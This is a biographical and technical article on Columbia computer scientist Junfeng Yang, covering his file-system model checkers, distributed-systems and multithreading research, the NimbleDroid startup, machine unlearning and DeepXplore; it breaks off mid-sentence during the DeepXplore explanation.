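# Junfeng Yang: from checking file systems at Stanford to machine learning security at Columbia

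## Education, university posts, awards and collaborators

Junfeng Yang is a computer scientist who works on the reliability and security of software and artificial intelligence systems. He is a professor at Columbia University in New York, where he has taught since 2008 and co-directs the Software Systems Lab. He first built tools that found bugs in file systems, the part of an operating system that organises data on disk, then worked on programs that do several things at once or run on many machines. Since about 2015, much of his research has been on machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples. His best-known papers in this field introduced the term "machine unlearning", for removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model, and DeepXplore, a tool for testing neural networks. He also co-founded NimbleDroid, whose software measured the speed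 of mobile apps.

Junfeng Yang is a common name, and automatic indexes mix up people who share it. The entry *Junfeng Yang, Ph.D* in Academic Tree, a database of advisers and their students, lists the Columbia professor's adviser and thesis correctly, but its publications include papers on lung cancer stem cells and on plants that draw copper out of soil.

### From Tsinghua to Columbia

Yang earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2000, followed by a master's degree in 2002 and a doctorate in 2008, both from Stanford. He was a Siebel Scholar in 2002. His doctoral adviser was Dawson Engler, who builds tools that find errors in operating systems, and his thesis was titled *Automatic detection of serious storage system errors via model checking*.

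Model checking is a form of verification, which aims to show that a stated property holds in all cases within defined limits. Testing runs a program on chosen inputs and looks for wrong results, so a failed test proves that there is a bug, but passed tests leave open every input that nobody tried. A model checker systematically explores the states a system can reach, looking for one that breaks a stated rule. If there are too many states to visit them all, it can still find bugs but cannot rule them out. In *Using Model Checking to Find Serious File System Errors*, Yang, Twohey and colleagues chose model checking because a computer can crash at any moment, and conventional testing would need an exponential number of cases to check recovery from every possible crash. Neural networks, the subject of Yang's later work, add a difficulty because nobody writes their rules by hand. A network computes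 with many numbers called weights, which are adjusted step by step during training until its outputs on example data come close to the desired ones.

After Stanford, Yang went to Microsoft Research Silicon Valley. Biographies describe him as either a postdoctoral researcher or a consultant there, and he was both. Columbia Engineering's older profile, *Junfeng Yang*, lists him as a postdoctoral fellow in 2007 and 2008 and a technical consultant from 2008 to 2012, so his consulting overlapped with his first years at Columbia. At Microsoft he extended eXplode, the storage checker from his doctoral work, to distributed systems, in which several machines cooperate on one task. The resulting tool, MoDist, went to Microsoft's product groups.

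Columbia hired Yang as an assistant professor in 2008 and promoted him to associate professor in 2013 and full professor in 2021, according to Columbia Engineering's current profile, *Junfeng Yang*. He also held an adjunct post at Tsinghua from 2013 to 2016. The courses Yang lists on an older home page follow his changing interests fairly closely. His first course, in autumn 2008, was "How to Make Reliable Software", and for the next few years he alternated between that subject and operating systems. A course on the security and robustness of machine learning followed in spring 2018, and one called "Agent for Work" in autumn 2025.

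Yang won three awards for young researchers early in his time at Columbia. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, gave him a CAREER award in 2011. CAREER awards are multi-year grants for faculty without tenure who propose a plan that combines research and teaching. Yang's appears to be a $350,702 grant to Columbia, listed in Grantome, a database of research funding, as running from February 2011 to January 2017. The abstract compares the project to animals that keep to familiar routes and so avoid the hazards of unknown ones. Yang's work on parallel programs in those years applied the same idea by having a program keep reusing a few orderings of its threads that had already worked.

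In 2012 he received a Sloan Research Fellowship and a Young Investigator award from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The Air Force award, like the NSF's, funds a proposed project, and it goes to scientists and engineers within a few years of their doctorate. The $50,000 Sloan fellowship depends more on the researcher's promise. According to Georgia Tech, peers nominate the candidates and a panel of senior scholars chooses among them. UT Austin counted 126 recipients in the United States and Canada that year, across all the sciences the foundation covers.

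### NimbleDroid

Around 2013, some of Yang's former students who worked on mobile apps complained to him that there were no good tools for finding out why an app was slow. Yang told this story in a webinar that Dreytser (2019) published as *How to Identify Client-Side Performance Bottlenecks*. He and a doctoral student, Younghoon Jeon, built an automatic profiler for Android, a tool that records how long each piece of a program takes to run. It used program analysis, in which one program examines another's code, and some machine learning. "I've always liked programming but hated the manual debugging process," he said later, in Columbia University's *CS Researchers Create Technology That Helps Developers with App Performance Testing*. Yang and Jeon founded NimbleDroid in 2014 with Yang as chief executive, licensed the technology exclusively from Columbia and raised seed funding. Yang spent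 a sabbatical working on the company in 2016.

A developer who wanted to use NimbleDroid uploaded the finished app, unmodified, and the company ran it on its own monitored devices. The main obstacle is noise, because the same app on the same phone rarely takes the same time to open twice. By 2019, according to Dreytser, the company dealt with this by using a room of identical phones with identical settings on one network connection. If a new version of an app then ran slower than the last, either the network had been slow or the code had changed, and the company could tell which from the processor time of each block of code. The tool compared every new version with the one before, so developers learned of a slowdown when they introduced it rather than from their users. Dreytser also showed what the tool could find in a released version of the fitness app Runtastic. Logging in took about 4.6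 seconds, and almost a second of that was spent in a free library for reading data, which was called by a third company's monitoring tool.

Yahoo and the clothing retailer Abercrombie & Fitch were among the early users of NimbleDroid, which had profiled more than 18,000 apps according to Columbia Engineering's *Startup NimbleDroid Speeds Up Android Apps*. Yang's home page also names Pinterest, Flipkart and Tinder as users. According to Columbia, Pinterest's engineers used the tool during a testing phase and resolved problems within 21 hours, whereas they had previously spent several days on problems that users reported after release.

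The best-documented customer is The New York Times, whose Android news app took 5.6 seconds to start on a Nexus 5 phone after a rewrite and 1.6 seconds once the developers had worked on it. Columbia's articles present this as NimbleDroid's achievement, and one of them rounds the 3.5-fold gain up to fourfold. The tool plays a smaller part in the developers' own account, which Nieman Lab (2016) linked to under the title *How The New York Times improved the startup time of its Android app*. The developers started with Android's built-in tracing and later switched to NimbleDroid, a profiler that made it easier to spot bottlenecks and compare runs. They sped up the app themselves by removing a programming language they hardly needed, reorganising how the app loaded stored data, and replacing a slow method of reading news data with custom code that was about ten times faster.

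HeadSpin, a Silicon Valley company that rented out remote phones for testing, bought NimbleDroid in March 2019 for an undisclosed price. Harris (2019), in *HeadSpin acquires performance testing company and launches new tools*, reported that all of NimbleDroid's employees would join HeadSpin and that Yang would become its chief scientist. Yang remained a Columbia professor, although he said in a webinar that June that he "was" one before NimbleDroid. Columbia's record of his appointments has no gap, he taught there in the spring of 2019 and of 2020, and the webinar's host introduced him as a Columbia professor. His current home page lists no position at HeadSpin.

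HeadSpin's founder, Manish Lachwani, pleaded guilty in 2023 to giving investors false revenue and customer figures while the company raised more than $100 million between 2017 and 2020. A federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in April 2024. The U.S. Attorney's Office announcement, *Silicon Valley Start-Up Founder Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, does not mention Yang or NimbleDroid. The private equity firm PartnerOne bought HeadSpin in July 2024, as Daily Research News reported in *New Home for App Testing Platform HeadSpin* (2024). An undated HeadSpin product sheet offers NimbleDroid under the name NimbleApp, for iPhones and mobile websites as well as Android.

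### The honours of 2025

In 2025, Yang received two awards from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing. He received them for work he had done since his early awards, which were based on his promise.

The first is the Mark Weiser Award, which the ACM's special interest group on operating systems, SIGOPS, has given since 2001 for research in the field. The prize is $1,000. Under the rules in ACM SIGOPS's *The Mark Weiser Award*, winners must have begun their careers no more than 20 years before nomination, and the committee looks for work that is "highly creative, innovative, and possibly high-risk". The first winner was Frans Kaashoek of MIT, who had supervised Engler's doctorate. Engler won in 2006, so Kaashoek, Engler and Yang are three successive academic generations to receive the award. SIGOPS also lists Yang as a member of the selection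 committee.

The second is his election as a 2025 ACM Fellow, a rank the society reserves for the top 1% of its members. Young (2026), in *Luca Carloni and Junfeng Yang Elected 2025 ACM Fellows*, gives the citation as "leadership and contributions to trustworthy software and AI systems". The 71 new Fellows in that round included the chair of Yang's department. The citation covers both halves of his career, as do the prizes for single papers. The file-system work won a best paper award in 2004, DeepXplore won another in 2017, and the unlearning paper won a Test-of-Time award in 2025, ten years after it appeared.

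### Collaborators and students

Engler, who co-wrote the file-system and storage papers of the Stanford years, is still at Stanford as an associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering, according to Stanford University's *Dawson Engler*. In 2002, before Yang had a company of his own, Engler and several of his students founded Coverity to sell software that finds bugs by analyzing source code. Madanlal Musuvathi, another co-author of the file-system paper, was at Microsoft Research by the time its journal version appeared.

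Yinzhi Cao came to Columbia as a postdoctoral researcher in August 2014, straight from a doctorate in web and smartphone security at Northwestern University. He stayed for one year, and his paper on machine unlearning, with Yang as the only co-author, dates from that year. According to his CV (Cao, 2025), he became an assistant professor at Lehigh University in August 2015 and moved in August 2018 to Johns Hopkins University, where he has been an associate professor since July 2024 and is technical director of the Information Security Institute. After leaving Columbia, he worked with Yang on DeepXplore and on a 2018 paper about repairing machine learning systems that have learned from polluted data.

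Suman Jana is a colleague of Yang's, not a former student. He joined Columbia's computer science department in January 2016, according to Columbia University's *Cybersecurity Committee*, and is now an associate professor. Jana says he treats neural networks as programs that one can test and formally verify. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that grew out of research by Jana and collaborators elsewhere, won the international neural network verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

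Kexin Pei, the first author of DeepXplore, did his doctorate under both Jana and Yang, finishing in 2023. He became a Neubauer Family Assistant Professor at the University of Chicago in 2024, and builds machine learning models that analyse and repair code. Pei's own publication list has about a dozen papers with Yang, the latest from 2025. It also includes SWE-bench, a paper from outside the Columbia group that is well known in AI. SWE-bench tests whether language models can fix real problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub.

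Two of Yang's other doctoral students, Jingyue Wu (2014) and Heming Cui (2015), worked with him on parallel programs. Wu went to Google, and Cui became a professor at the University of Hong Kong. Chengzhi Mao, who finished in the same year as Pei, also went to Google before taking a faculty post at Rutgers. By Young's count in January 2026, ten students had completed doctorates under Yang, and he was advising or co-advising twelve more.

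## Systematic checking of storage systems and concurrent programs

When a program saves a file, the operating system usually holds the change in memory and writes it to disk later, in whatever order is efficient for the hardware. If the power fails in between, only some of the changes may have reached the disk. With three blocks of data waiting to be written, each of which may or may not reach the disk before a crash, the disk can end up in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different states. With twenty blocks, there are more than a million. Crash recovery has to work from every one of these states, and Yang and colleagues estimated that testing a single one by crashing and rebooting a machine takes a minute or more.

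### FiSC: Linux inside a model checker

Traditional model checking works on an abstract description of a system, which someone has to write. For a file system, that description can grow as large as the code, and it goes out of date when the code changes. FiSC (File System Checker, 2004) checked the real code instead. It ran the whole Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, inside CMC, a model checker from the group's earlier work. This let FiSC stop the kernel, save a copy of its memory and disk, and later restart it from that copy.

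The search begins with an empty, formatted disk. FiSC takes a saved state from a queue, applies one operation to it, such as creating a directory or renaming a file, and checks the result for errors. If the new state passes and differs from all earlier ones, FiSC adds it to the queue. It then restores the saved state and tries the next operation, until it has tried them all. When FiSC compares states, it ignores details such as times and file names, so it treats a directory with files "a" and "b" the same as one with files "1" and "2".

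FiSC also branches at choice points inside the kernel. Two of the file systems it checked, ext3 and ReiserFS, save part of their data after a certain time. The researchers replaced the clock check with a call to choose(2), which returns 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, so FiSC explored both saving and not saving in every state that reached that line. They used the same method for memory requests, so failures that are rare in everyday use come up in the search as often as successes.

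FiSC detects errors by comparing a file system with two expected versions of it. The first holds what all the operations so far should have produced, and FiSC builds it by imitating each operation according to published standards. The second holds what should survive a crash. FiSC's three main targets, ext3, ReiserFS and IBM's JFS, all rely on a journal for crash recovery, a log on disk in which they record changes before applying them. To test recovery, FiSC takes the blocks waiting to be written, writes different subsets of them to copies of the disk, runs the file system's own repair program, fsck, on each copy, and compares the repaired version with the expected one.

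The power can fail again while fsck is running. FiSC checked this by stopping fsck partway and running it again, which multiplies the number of cases. Yang's *EXPLODE* lecture slides show how to skip some of them. In the example, a disk has three blocks, all set to 0, and fsck changes each to 1. A crash partway can leave the disk in any of seven altered states. But fsck's result depends only on the first block's value, because it overwrites the other blocks before reading them. In three of the seven states the first block is still 0, so fsck would do exactly what it did before, and FiSC doesn't need to run it on them.

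FiSC found 32 bugs. Four were outside the three main targets, with two in the older ext2 and two in code that all Linux file systems share.

| Type of bug | Shared code | ext2 | ext3 | JFS | ReiserFS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of data already safely stored | – | – | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Damaged disk marked as clean | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Security hole | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
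| Kernel crash | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 5 | 21 | 2 | 32 |

The table's bug counts are a poor guide to which file system was best. JFS has the highest count partly because its developers responded so quickly that the researchers could apply the fixes and keep searching. By the time of publication, developers had fixed 21 of the 32 bugs and confirmed another nine.

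All three main targets had the same mistake in their recovery code. After a crash, fsck replays the journal and then clears it. The replayed changes must reach the disk before the journal is cleared, or a second crash can destroy both. ext3's programmers had included a command to force the changes to disk first, but it did nothing because somebody had replaced it with an empty definition when moving the code out of the kernel. JFS and ReiserFS did not enforce this order at all. Another JFS bug could lose whole directories and had been there since the first version of its fsck, more than three years earlier. "I'm sure this has bitten us before," the JFS developer Dave Kleikamp wrote to the group. Using FiSC's record of every step that led to the error, the developers wrote a patch in a couple of days.

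The patches were not always right. When FiSC reported two kernel crashes in JFS, the developers sent a patch that fixed both, but FiSC found a new crash within seconds. A second patch fixed the new crash, but fsck would now delete an entire directory, which was worse than the original problem.

Anyone can replay a bug that FiSC reports, but Yang and colleagues acknowledged that its searches were far from complete. The disks they used held between 2 and 30 megabytes and at most 15 files and directories, so FiSC missed bugs that appear only in large directories. Only one process used the file system at a time. After a crash, FiSC checked names, sizes and directory structure but not whether the contents of files had survived. It also ran out of memory long before it had explored every state, after 10,800 states for ext3 and 630 for ReiserFS.

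FiSC's most troubling limitation is that it relied on fsck to define correct recovery. The researchers had not written the file systems and had no exact specification of what each should restore, so they ran fsck on the disk after each completed change and took its output as the right answer. They argued that fsck would rarely fail on an undamaged disk, and even more rarely fail in the same way on all the crashed disks they compared with it. This is reasonable for occasional errors, but if fsck always dropped a certain kind of file, the file would be missing from both sides of the comparison and FiSC would not report the error.

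### eXplode: the checker inside the running system

FiSC also took a lot of work to use. Setting it up for a new file system took at least a week, and a new version of the kernel could take months. FiSC had put the operating system inside the checking tool. *eXplode* (Yang, Sar and Engler, 2006) did the reverse, which Yang's slides describe as "jam tool into OS". It left Linux running normally and added a small module, plus 328 lines of kernel changes that mostly record what the kernel does. Yang calls this paper his favourite description of the approach.

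The memory of a live kernel is hard to copy and restore, so eXplode saves the list of choices that led to a state. To return to that state, it unmounts the file system, which clears its data from memory, loads a fresh disk and makes the same choices again. This works only if the same choices always lead to the same state. eXplode therefore uses simulated disks, which do not interrupt the kernel at unpredictable moments, and controls when the file system's background tasks run.

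Their example checker fits on a page. Each round starts with choose(4), which picks whether to create a directory, remove one, create a test file or delete it. For either directory operation, choose(5) then picks one of five names. After the test file is created, choose(2) picks between two standard commands for forcing data to disk, sync for everything and fsync for a single file. Deleting the file involves no further choice, so one round has 5 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 13 branches.

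Once the test file is on disk, eXplode generates the disks that a crash at that moment could leave, repairs each one, and looks for a file containing the word "test". On JFS, the file was sometimes empty even though fsync had returned successfully. This happened when JFS reused the internal record of a deleted directory for the new file. The checker has no code that refers to such records, and it found the bug by trying every sequence. Creating a directory, removing it and creating the file takes three rounds, and with 13 branches per round there are 2,197 sequences.

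The group checked 17 storage systems and found 36 bugs, with at least one in each system. Ten Linux file systems had 18 of the bugs, including one that FiSC had already reported but nobody had fixed. The Berkeley DB database had six. Three version control systems, which keep the history of shared files, had five, and all three contained the same mistake. To replace a file safely, they wrote the new version under a temporary name and then renamed it, but they did not force its contents to disk before renaming it, so a crash could destroy the file. The other seven bugs were in software that sits between a file system and the disk or network. In VMware's GSX virtual machine, for example, a sync command only moved data into the host computer's memory, even with the setting meant to prevent this.

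eXplode was easier to use than FiSC, but it could not finish a search either. In a 20-hour run on ext3 it checked 230,744 crashes on 327 arrangements of files and directories, and the run ended because Linux kept losing memory. If a state allowed too many crashed disks, eXplode could check a random sample of them. And none of the ten file systems had precise rules for what should survive a crash, so the researchers wrote checks for the special cases where the right answer was fairly clear.

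*Model-Checking Support for File System Development* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents MCFS, a later checker that gives two file systems the same operations and looks for any difference in the results, so it needs no expected file system. Yang had used the same idea on neural networks in DeepXplore four years earlier. MCFS does not rely on fsck, but it misses any error that the two file systems share. It also has trouble saving and restoring a live kernel's memory. For ordinary Linux file systems, the researchers disconnected and reconnected the file system around every operation, which was slow and hid any bug that depends on what is in memory. They wrote a new file system, VeriFS, with built-in commands to save and restore its state, and argued that other developers should design theirs the same way.

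Su and colleagues wrote that CMC, on which FiSC was built, required so many changes to the code that its results were less trustworthy. This criticism is fair, and Yang's group had complained about the same changes when they replaced FiSC. Su and colleagues also wrote that earlier model checkers for file systems dealt only with crashes, which is wrong for FiSC and eXplode. Both checked ordinary operations too, and one bug FiSC found was in a command that created a file and then reported that it had failed. Their remark that model checking was still not part of file system development, 17 years after FiSC, is more revealing about Yang's early work.

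### MoDist: messages, clocks and failing machines

In a distributed system, machines can crash separately, and the network can lose, delay or reorder their messages. MoDist, which Yang built with colleagues at Microsoft and Tsinghua, extended the method to these events. It puts a thin layer between each program and Windows. When a program is about to receive a message, start a thread or write to disk, the layer pauses it and reports the action to a central controller, which decides which action happens next and whether it fails. The tester only has to supply a short file listing how to start each program.

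Timeouts were particularly difficult to check. A machine usually decides that another has failed when no answer arrives within a set time. The code often just compares that limit with the current time, which a checker cannot detect from outside the program. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *MODIST*, noticed that programmers nearly always make this comparison soon after reading the clock. In Berkeley DB, 12 of the 13 comparisons were within a few lines of the clock reading. MODIST could therefore find the comparisons by analysing the code, then give the program a false time to explore both outcomes. The false clock also let MODIST skip the time that programs spend waiting, which made some runs up to 216 times faster.

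MoDist found 35 bugs in three systems, and developers had confirmed 31 of them when the paper appeared. Seven were in Berkeley DB, 13 in MPS and 15 in PacificA. MPS had managed Microsoft data centres with more than 100,000 machines for over two years, and PacificA was a storage system that some of the researchers had built. Ten of the bugs were flaws in the protocols, the rules by which the machines cooperate. In Berkeley DB, one machine acts as the primary and sends its changes to the others. If it crashed after sending a page of data but before sending the matching log entry, the others stayed in a recovery mode in which the protocol did not allow them to become primary, so the group could never choose a new one.

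None of the bugs broke a safety rule, such as the rule that all copies must agree on the same sequence of commands. The researchers thought this was probably because the systems were mature. It could also mean that MoDist had not searched far enough. In their own measurements, the search quickly became less complete as machines and messages were added. With two machines receiving at most two messages each, MPS had 115,425 distinct orderings, and a method that skips reorderings with no effect covered them all in 134,627 runs. With three machines and no limit on messages, the same method reached fewer than 30 different states of the protocol in 50,000 runs, and choosing at random did better. A combination of the two did best, but it still could not cover every possible ordering.

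### Stable multithreading: fewer orderings to check

At Columbia, Yang worked on multithreaded programs, which split their work among threads that run at the same time and share memory. The order in which the threads' steps happen is called a schedule, and Yang tried to reduce the number of possible schedules. If *m* threads take *k* steps each, there are (*mk*)! / (*k*!)^*m* possible schedules. Two threads of ten steps each have 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756 schedules, and three have more than 5.5 trillion.

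Most schedules are harmless, but a few can cause serious errors. Suppose a bank account holds $500, and one thread deposits $100 while another withdraws $100. The first thread reads the balance and calculates a new balance of $600. Before it stores the result, the second thread subtracts $100 from the original balance and stores $400. The first thread then stores $600, which erases the withdrawal. Programmers call this a data race, and a test will miss it if the threads run in a harmless order.

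Many researchers, including Yang's group, had tried to solve the problem by making programs deterministic, so that the same input always leads to the same schedule. In *Determinism Is Overrated*, Yang, Cui and Wu (2013) argued that determinism is neither sufficient nor necessary for reliability. A deterministic system may still use a different schedule for every input, so changing one bit of a file could move the program from a tested schedule to a faulty one. A program that chooses unpredictably between only two schedules is nondeterministic but easy to check. The important quantity is the total number of schedules across all inputs. Cui (2015) based his doctoral thesis, *Stable Multithreading*, on the same diagnosis.

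The group's first system, Tern, records a schedule that worked, along with the conditions an input must meet to use it, and reuses the schedule whenever a new input meets them. It suits programs in which the data hardly affects how the threads interact. In *Determinism Is Not Enough*, Yang, Cui and colleagues give the example of PBZip2, which compresses a file by dividing it among threads. The file's contents don't affect which thread gets which piece. Under normal conditions, each number of threads needs only two schedules, one for files that divide evenly and one for the rest, so testing 32 schedules covers every setting from 1 to 16 threads. As long as the program keeps to the tested schedules, this gives complete coverage of thread orderings. MoDist reached complete coverage only on a toy configuration. Testing the schedules can still miss an ordinary mistake in the compression code that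 only certain files trigger.

Tern fixed the order only of synchronization operations, the steps by which threads wait for one another, such as taking a lock. A data race happens outside those steps and could still make the program depart from its schedule. Fixing the order of every memory access would prevent this, but in earlier work it had made programs 1.2 to 6 times as slow. Peregrine, the group's second system, relied on races being rare. In seven programs with known races, the researchers found at most ten per run, among millions of memory accesses. Peregrine found the races in a recorded run and fixed the order of memory accesses only where they occurred. It slowed most programs by less than 15%.

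*Parrot* (2013) describes a simpler system that does not need to record anything. Parrot makes threads take turns at synchronization operations in a fixed rotation. If this slows a program down too much, the developer can add hints to the code to allow other orders. On 108 programs, developers needed an average of 1.2 lines of hints per program, and the average overhead was 12.7%, or 6.9% for the 55 real-world programs among them. Like Tern, Parrot does nothing about data races. When combined with the model checker dbug, Parrot increased the share of schedules that dbug could cover in 56 programs by factors from a million to 10^19,734. These factors are so large mostly because the programs had so many possible schedules to begin with, not because dbug ran that many more tests.

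The main objection to fixing schedules is that it slows programs down. Zhao, Qiu and Jin (2019) point out that rotation works well only if all threads synchronize at about the same rate, since otherwise some must wait their turn. In *Lazy Determinism for Faster Deterministic Multithreading*, Merrifield, Roghanchi and colleagues object to putting all synchronization operations in a single order, even those on unrelated locks, because this severely slows programs that use many small locks so that threads rarely block each other. Yang and colleagues had answered the general concern about speed in 2013 by saying that most users would prefer a slightly slower program that gives correct results to a faster one that often crashes. That is probably true of a 7% slowdown, but it does not address programs that slow down a lot.

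Some programs also have schedules that depend closely on their data. Yang and colleagues give the example of pfscan, which searches files for a word and takes a lock each time it finds a match. A schedule recorded for one set of files is unlikely to fit another, unless the developer marks that lock to be left out. The approach still has supporters outside Columbia. Zhao, Qiu, Shao and colleagues (2022) compared the existing designs for deterministic multithreading and judged stable ordering of synchronization operations the most cost-effective. Three of these researchers, Zhao, Qiu and Jin, had written the 2019 criticism of rotation, so they objected to how Parrot chose its schedules, not to fixing schedules.

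## The turn to machine unlearning and neural network testing

Yang moved into machine learning between 2015 and 2018. He and Yinzhi Cao published the machine unlearning paper in 2015, and he published DeepXplore with Kexin Pei, Cao and Suman Jana in 2017. In spring 2018 he first taught his course on the security and robustness of machine learning, which he taught four more times by the end of 2021. He also continued his systems research. In 2016, for example, his group published Shuffler, which keeps moving a running program's code around in memory so that attackers cannot rely on finding it.

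### Forgetting by subtraction

Deleting a record does not undo what a system has already computed from it. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang described a member of their lab who lent a laptop to a friend. The friend searched Google for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search. They also considered more serious cases, such as a patient who wants to withdraw medical data from a model that leaks it, or the operator of a malware detector who needs to remove training data that an attacker planted.

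Deleting the data and retraining the model is the obvious remedy, but this took more than a day for one of the systems Cao and Yang tested. They instead rewrote the learning algorithm in summation form, so that the model depends on the data only through a few sums. The system removes an example by subtracting the example's contribution from each sum and recalculating the model.

This is easiest to see in a naive Bayes spam filter, which needs only counts to estimate how often each word appears in spam. Suppose the filter was trained on 1,000 spam messages and 200 of them contain the word "prize", so its estimate is 20%. If an attacker turns out to have planted 50 of the messages, all containing "prize", the filter can subtract 50 from both counts to get 150/950, or 15.8%. Retraining on the other 950 messages would give the same figure, but subtracting avoids having to reread them.

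In general, the system stores sums G₁ to G*ₘ*, where each G*ₖ* adds up a function g*ₖ* over all the training examples. In the spam filter, one such function equals 1 for a spam message that contains "prize" and 0 for any other message. To forget an example *p*, the system replaces each G*ₖ* with G*ₖ* − g*ₖ*(*p*). The number of sums doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so in theory the speedup over retraining grows in proportion to that size.

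Other algorithms recompute their sums repeatedly. K-means clustering, which sorts data into groups, assigns each point to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving. Removing one point can change every later round. Cao and Yang therefore subtracted the point from the final sums and let the algorithm continue from there, since the old solution should be nearly right for the remaining data.

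They tried unlearning on four existing systems. For LensKit, which recommends films and books, they reproduced a known attack that uses changes in the recommendations to work out what a user has rated. For the other three, they devised their own attacks, which planted misleading training data to lower the detection rate.

| System | Detection rate when clean / polluted / after forgetting | Retraining | Forgetting one item | Speedup |
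|---|---|---|---|---|
| LensKit (recommendations) | – | 4 min 56 s | 45 s | 6.6 times |
| Zozzle (malicious JavaScript) | 93.1% / 37.8% / 93.1% | 26 hours | 0.99 s | 95,000 times |
| Social network spam filter | 99.1% / 17.6% / 98.5% | 30 min | 0.02 s | 84,000 times |
| PJScan (malicious PDFs) | 81.5% / 46.2% / 81.5% | 0.157 s | 0.156 s | none |

PJScan gained nothing because its data consisted of 65 files, so the program spent most of its time starting and stopping. Cao and Yang could not convert the spam filter's decision tree to summation form, so its speedup came from an existing method for updating trees. The resulting filter matched the original system on 99.4% of test posts. Zozzle is therefore the only system in which the new method saved so much time, and that figure is for removing a single sample. The time grows with the number of samples, and the attack on Zozzle involved polluted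 samples equal to about a tenth of the training set, so removing them all would probably take hours. Cao and Yang estimate that retraining becomes faster once the data to forget exceeds 63% of the total.

Methods for removing data from a trained model existed before 2015. In 2001, Cauwenberghs and Poggio had shown how to do it for support vector machines, a common type of classifier, under the name "decremental learning". According to *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021), by Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, the main purpose of that line of work was to estimate how well a model would do on new data. Other researchers had already used the summation form to speed up training by dividing the work among a computer's cores. Cao told Lehigh Engineering, in *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*, that he believed he and Yang were the first to connect it with unlearning.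 Cao and Yang also supplied the term and a recipe that covers a whole system, including the step that chooses which features of the data to use.

Sekhari and colleagues credit Cao and Yang with the term "machine unlearning" but describe their algorithms as restricted to "very structured problems". The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had published their paper, gave it a Test-of-Time Award in 2025. By then, much unlearning research dealt with models that the paper's method does not apply to.

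### Why deep networks are harder

A message always contributes the same amount to each count in the spam filter, but an example's contribution to a deep network keeps changing during training. At each step of gradient descent, the computer calculates how each example in a batch would shift the weights and adds up the results. This is a sum, and Cao and Yang listed gradient descent among the algorithms their approach covers. But each shift depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier example. Removing one example slightly changes the first step that used it, so every later step starts from different weights. Finding the right sums for step 1,000 would require redoing the steps before it. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning*, add that training usually picks its batches at random, which makes one example's effect even harder to trace.

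Continuing from the old solution, the method used for k-means, doesn't solve the problem for deep networks. It works for support vector machines because they have a single best solution, which the algorithm reaches from any starting point. A deep network can reach many different solutions, and the one it reaches from the old weights may still reflect the data it should have forgotten. Cao and Yang's standard was loose on this point, because it counted forgetting as complete if the result matched one that retraining could have produced. Networks usually start from random weights, so the old weights are a possible starting point, though an extremely unlikely one.

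Later definitions deal with this by comparing probabilities. In the version given by Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, an unlearning method meets the standard (ε, δ) if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in *S*] + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. If both are 0, the method is exact, which Yoon and colleagues say is rarely attainable for large models.

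Exact removal from neural networks is possible if developers plan for it before training. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes SISA, a 2021 method that splits the training data into shards, so that a deletion affects only the model trained on one shard. With ten equal shards, a deletion requires repeating about a tenth of the training. This is still very expensive for the largest models, and it doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example.

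Most unlearning methods for models that generate text or images therefore try instead to make unwanted outputs less likely, through further training or filters around the model. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression and argue that suppression and removal can't substitute for each other. A suppressed fact may still be in the model and appear in response to a different prompt. A model retrained without a certain phone number could still produce it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. They doubt that unlearning will ever ensure full compliance with privacy or copyright law, but they think it can help.

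Two papers from 2026 would settle the confusion by restricting the word "unlearning", but in opposite directions. Yoon and colleagues want to keep it for the original problem of matching a model retrained without specified data. They object to benchmarks that reward a model for failing to answer, because a model that refuses every question would score well, while a properly retrained one might still answer some questions using what it learned from other data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, by Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, would call the original problem "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept on the basis of some examples. Suppose a developer removes two pictures of circles from the training data but leaves many others in. The retrained network will still recognise circles, which is acceptable if the aim was to remove the two pictures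 at their owner's request, but not if it was to remove the concept of a circle.

The two papers agree on the distinction and differ only over which problem to call unlearning. Cao and Yang's method is of little use for language models, but their standard of comparison, a system retrained without the data, is still the starting point for both papers. Current methods often fail to meet that standard, and *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports inconsistencies between existing methods and the original definition.

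### DeepXplore: looking for disagreement

Unlearning requires knowing which data is bad, and Cao and Yang treated finding that data as a separate problem. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) took up a related problem, finding a network's mistakes. The usual way to test a network was to collect examples, have people label them, and count wrong answers. This is expensive, and the examples may not include rare situations. *DeepXplore* avoided the labels with differential testing, which gives the same input to several networks built for the same task. If two driving networks steer left and a third steers right, at least one of them is probably wrong.

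They also wanted to measure how much of a network a set of tests had exercised. Programmers often use code coverage for this, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, but a network uses the same code for every input. A single random input was enough to reach 100% code coverage in most of the networks they tested. They proposed neuron coverage instead:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold ÷ all neurons

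If an image activates neurons 1 to 4 in a network of ten neurons, coverage is 40%. A second image that activates neurons 3 to 6 adds two new ones and brings coverage to 60%. Coverage also depends on the threshold, because a neuron with an output of 0.6 counts as active at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

DeepXplore starts from an unlabelled input that all the networks classify the same way, say as a car. It picks one network to change its answer, and one neuron that no test has activated yet. With three networks, it then tries to increase

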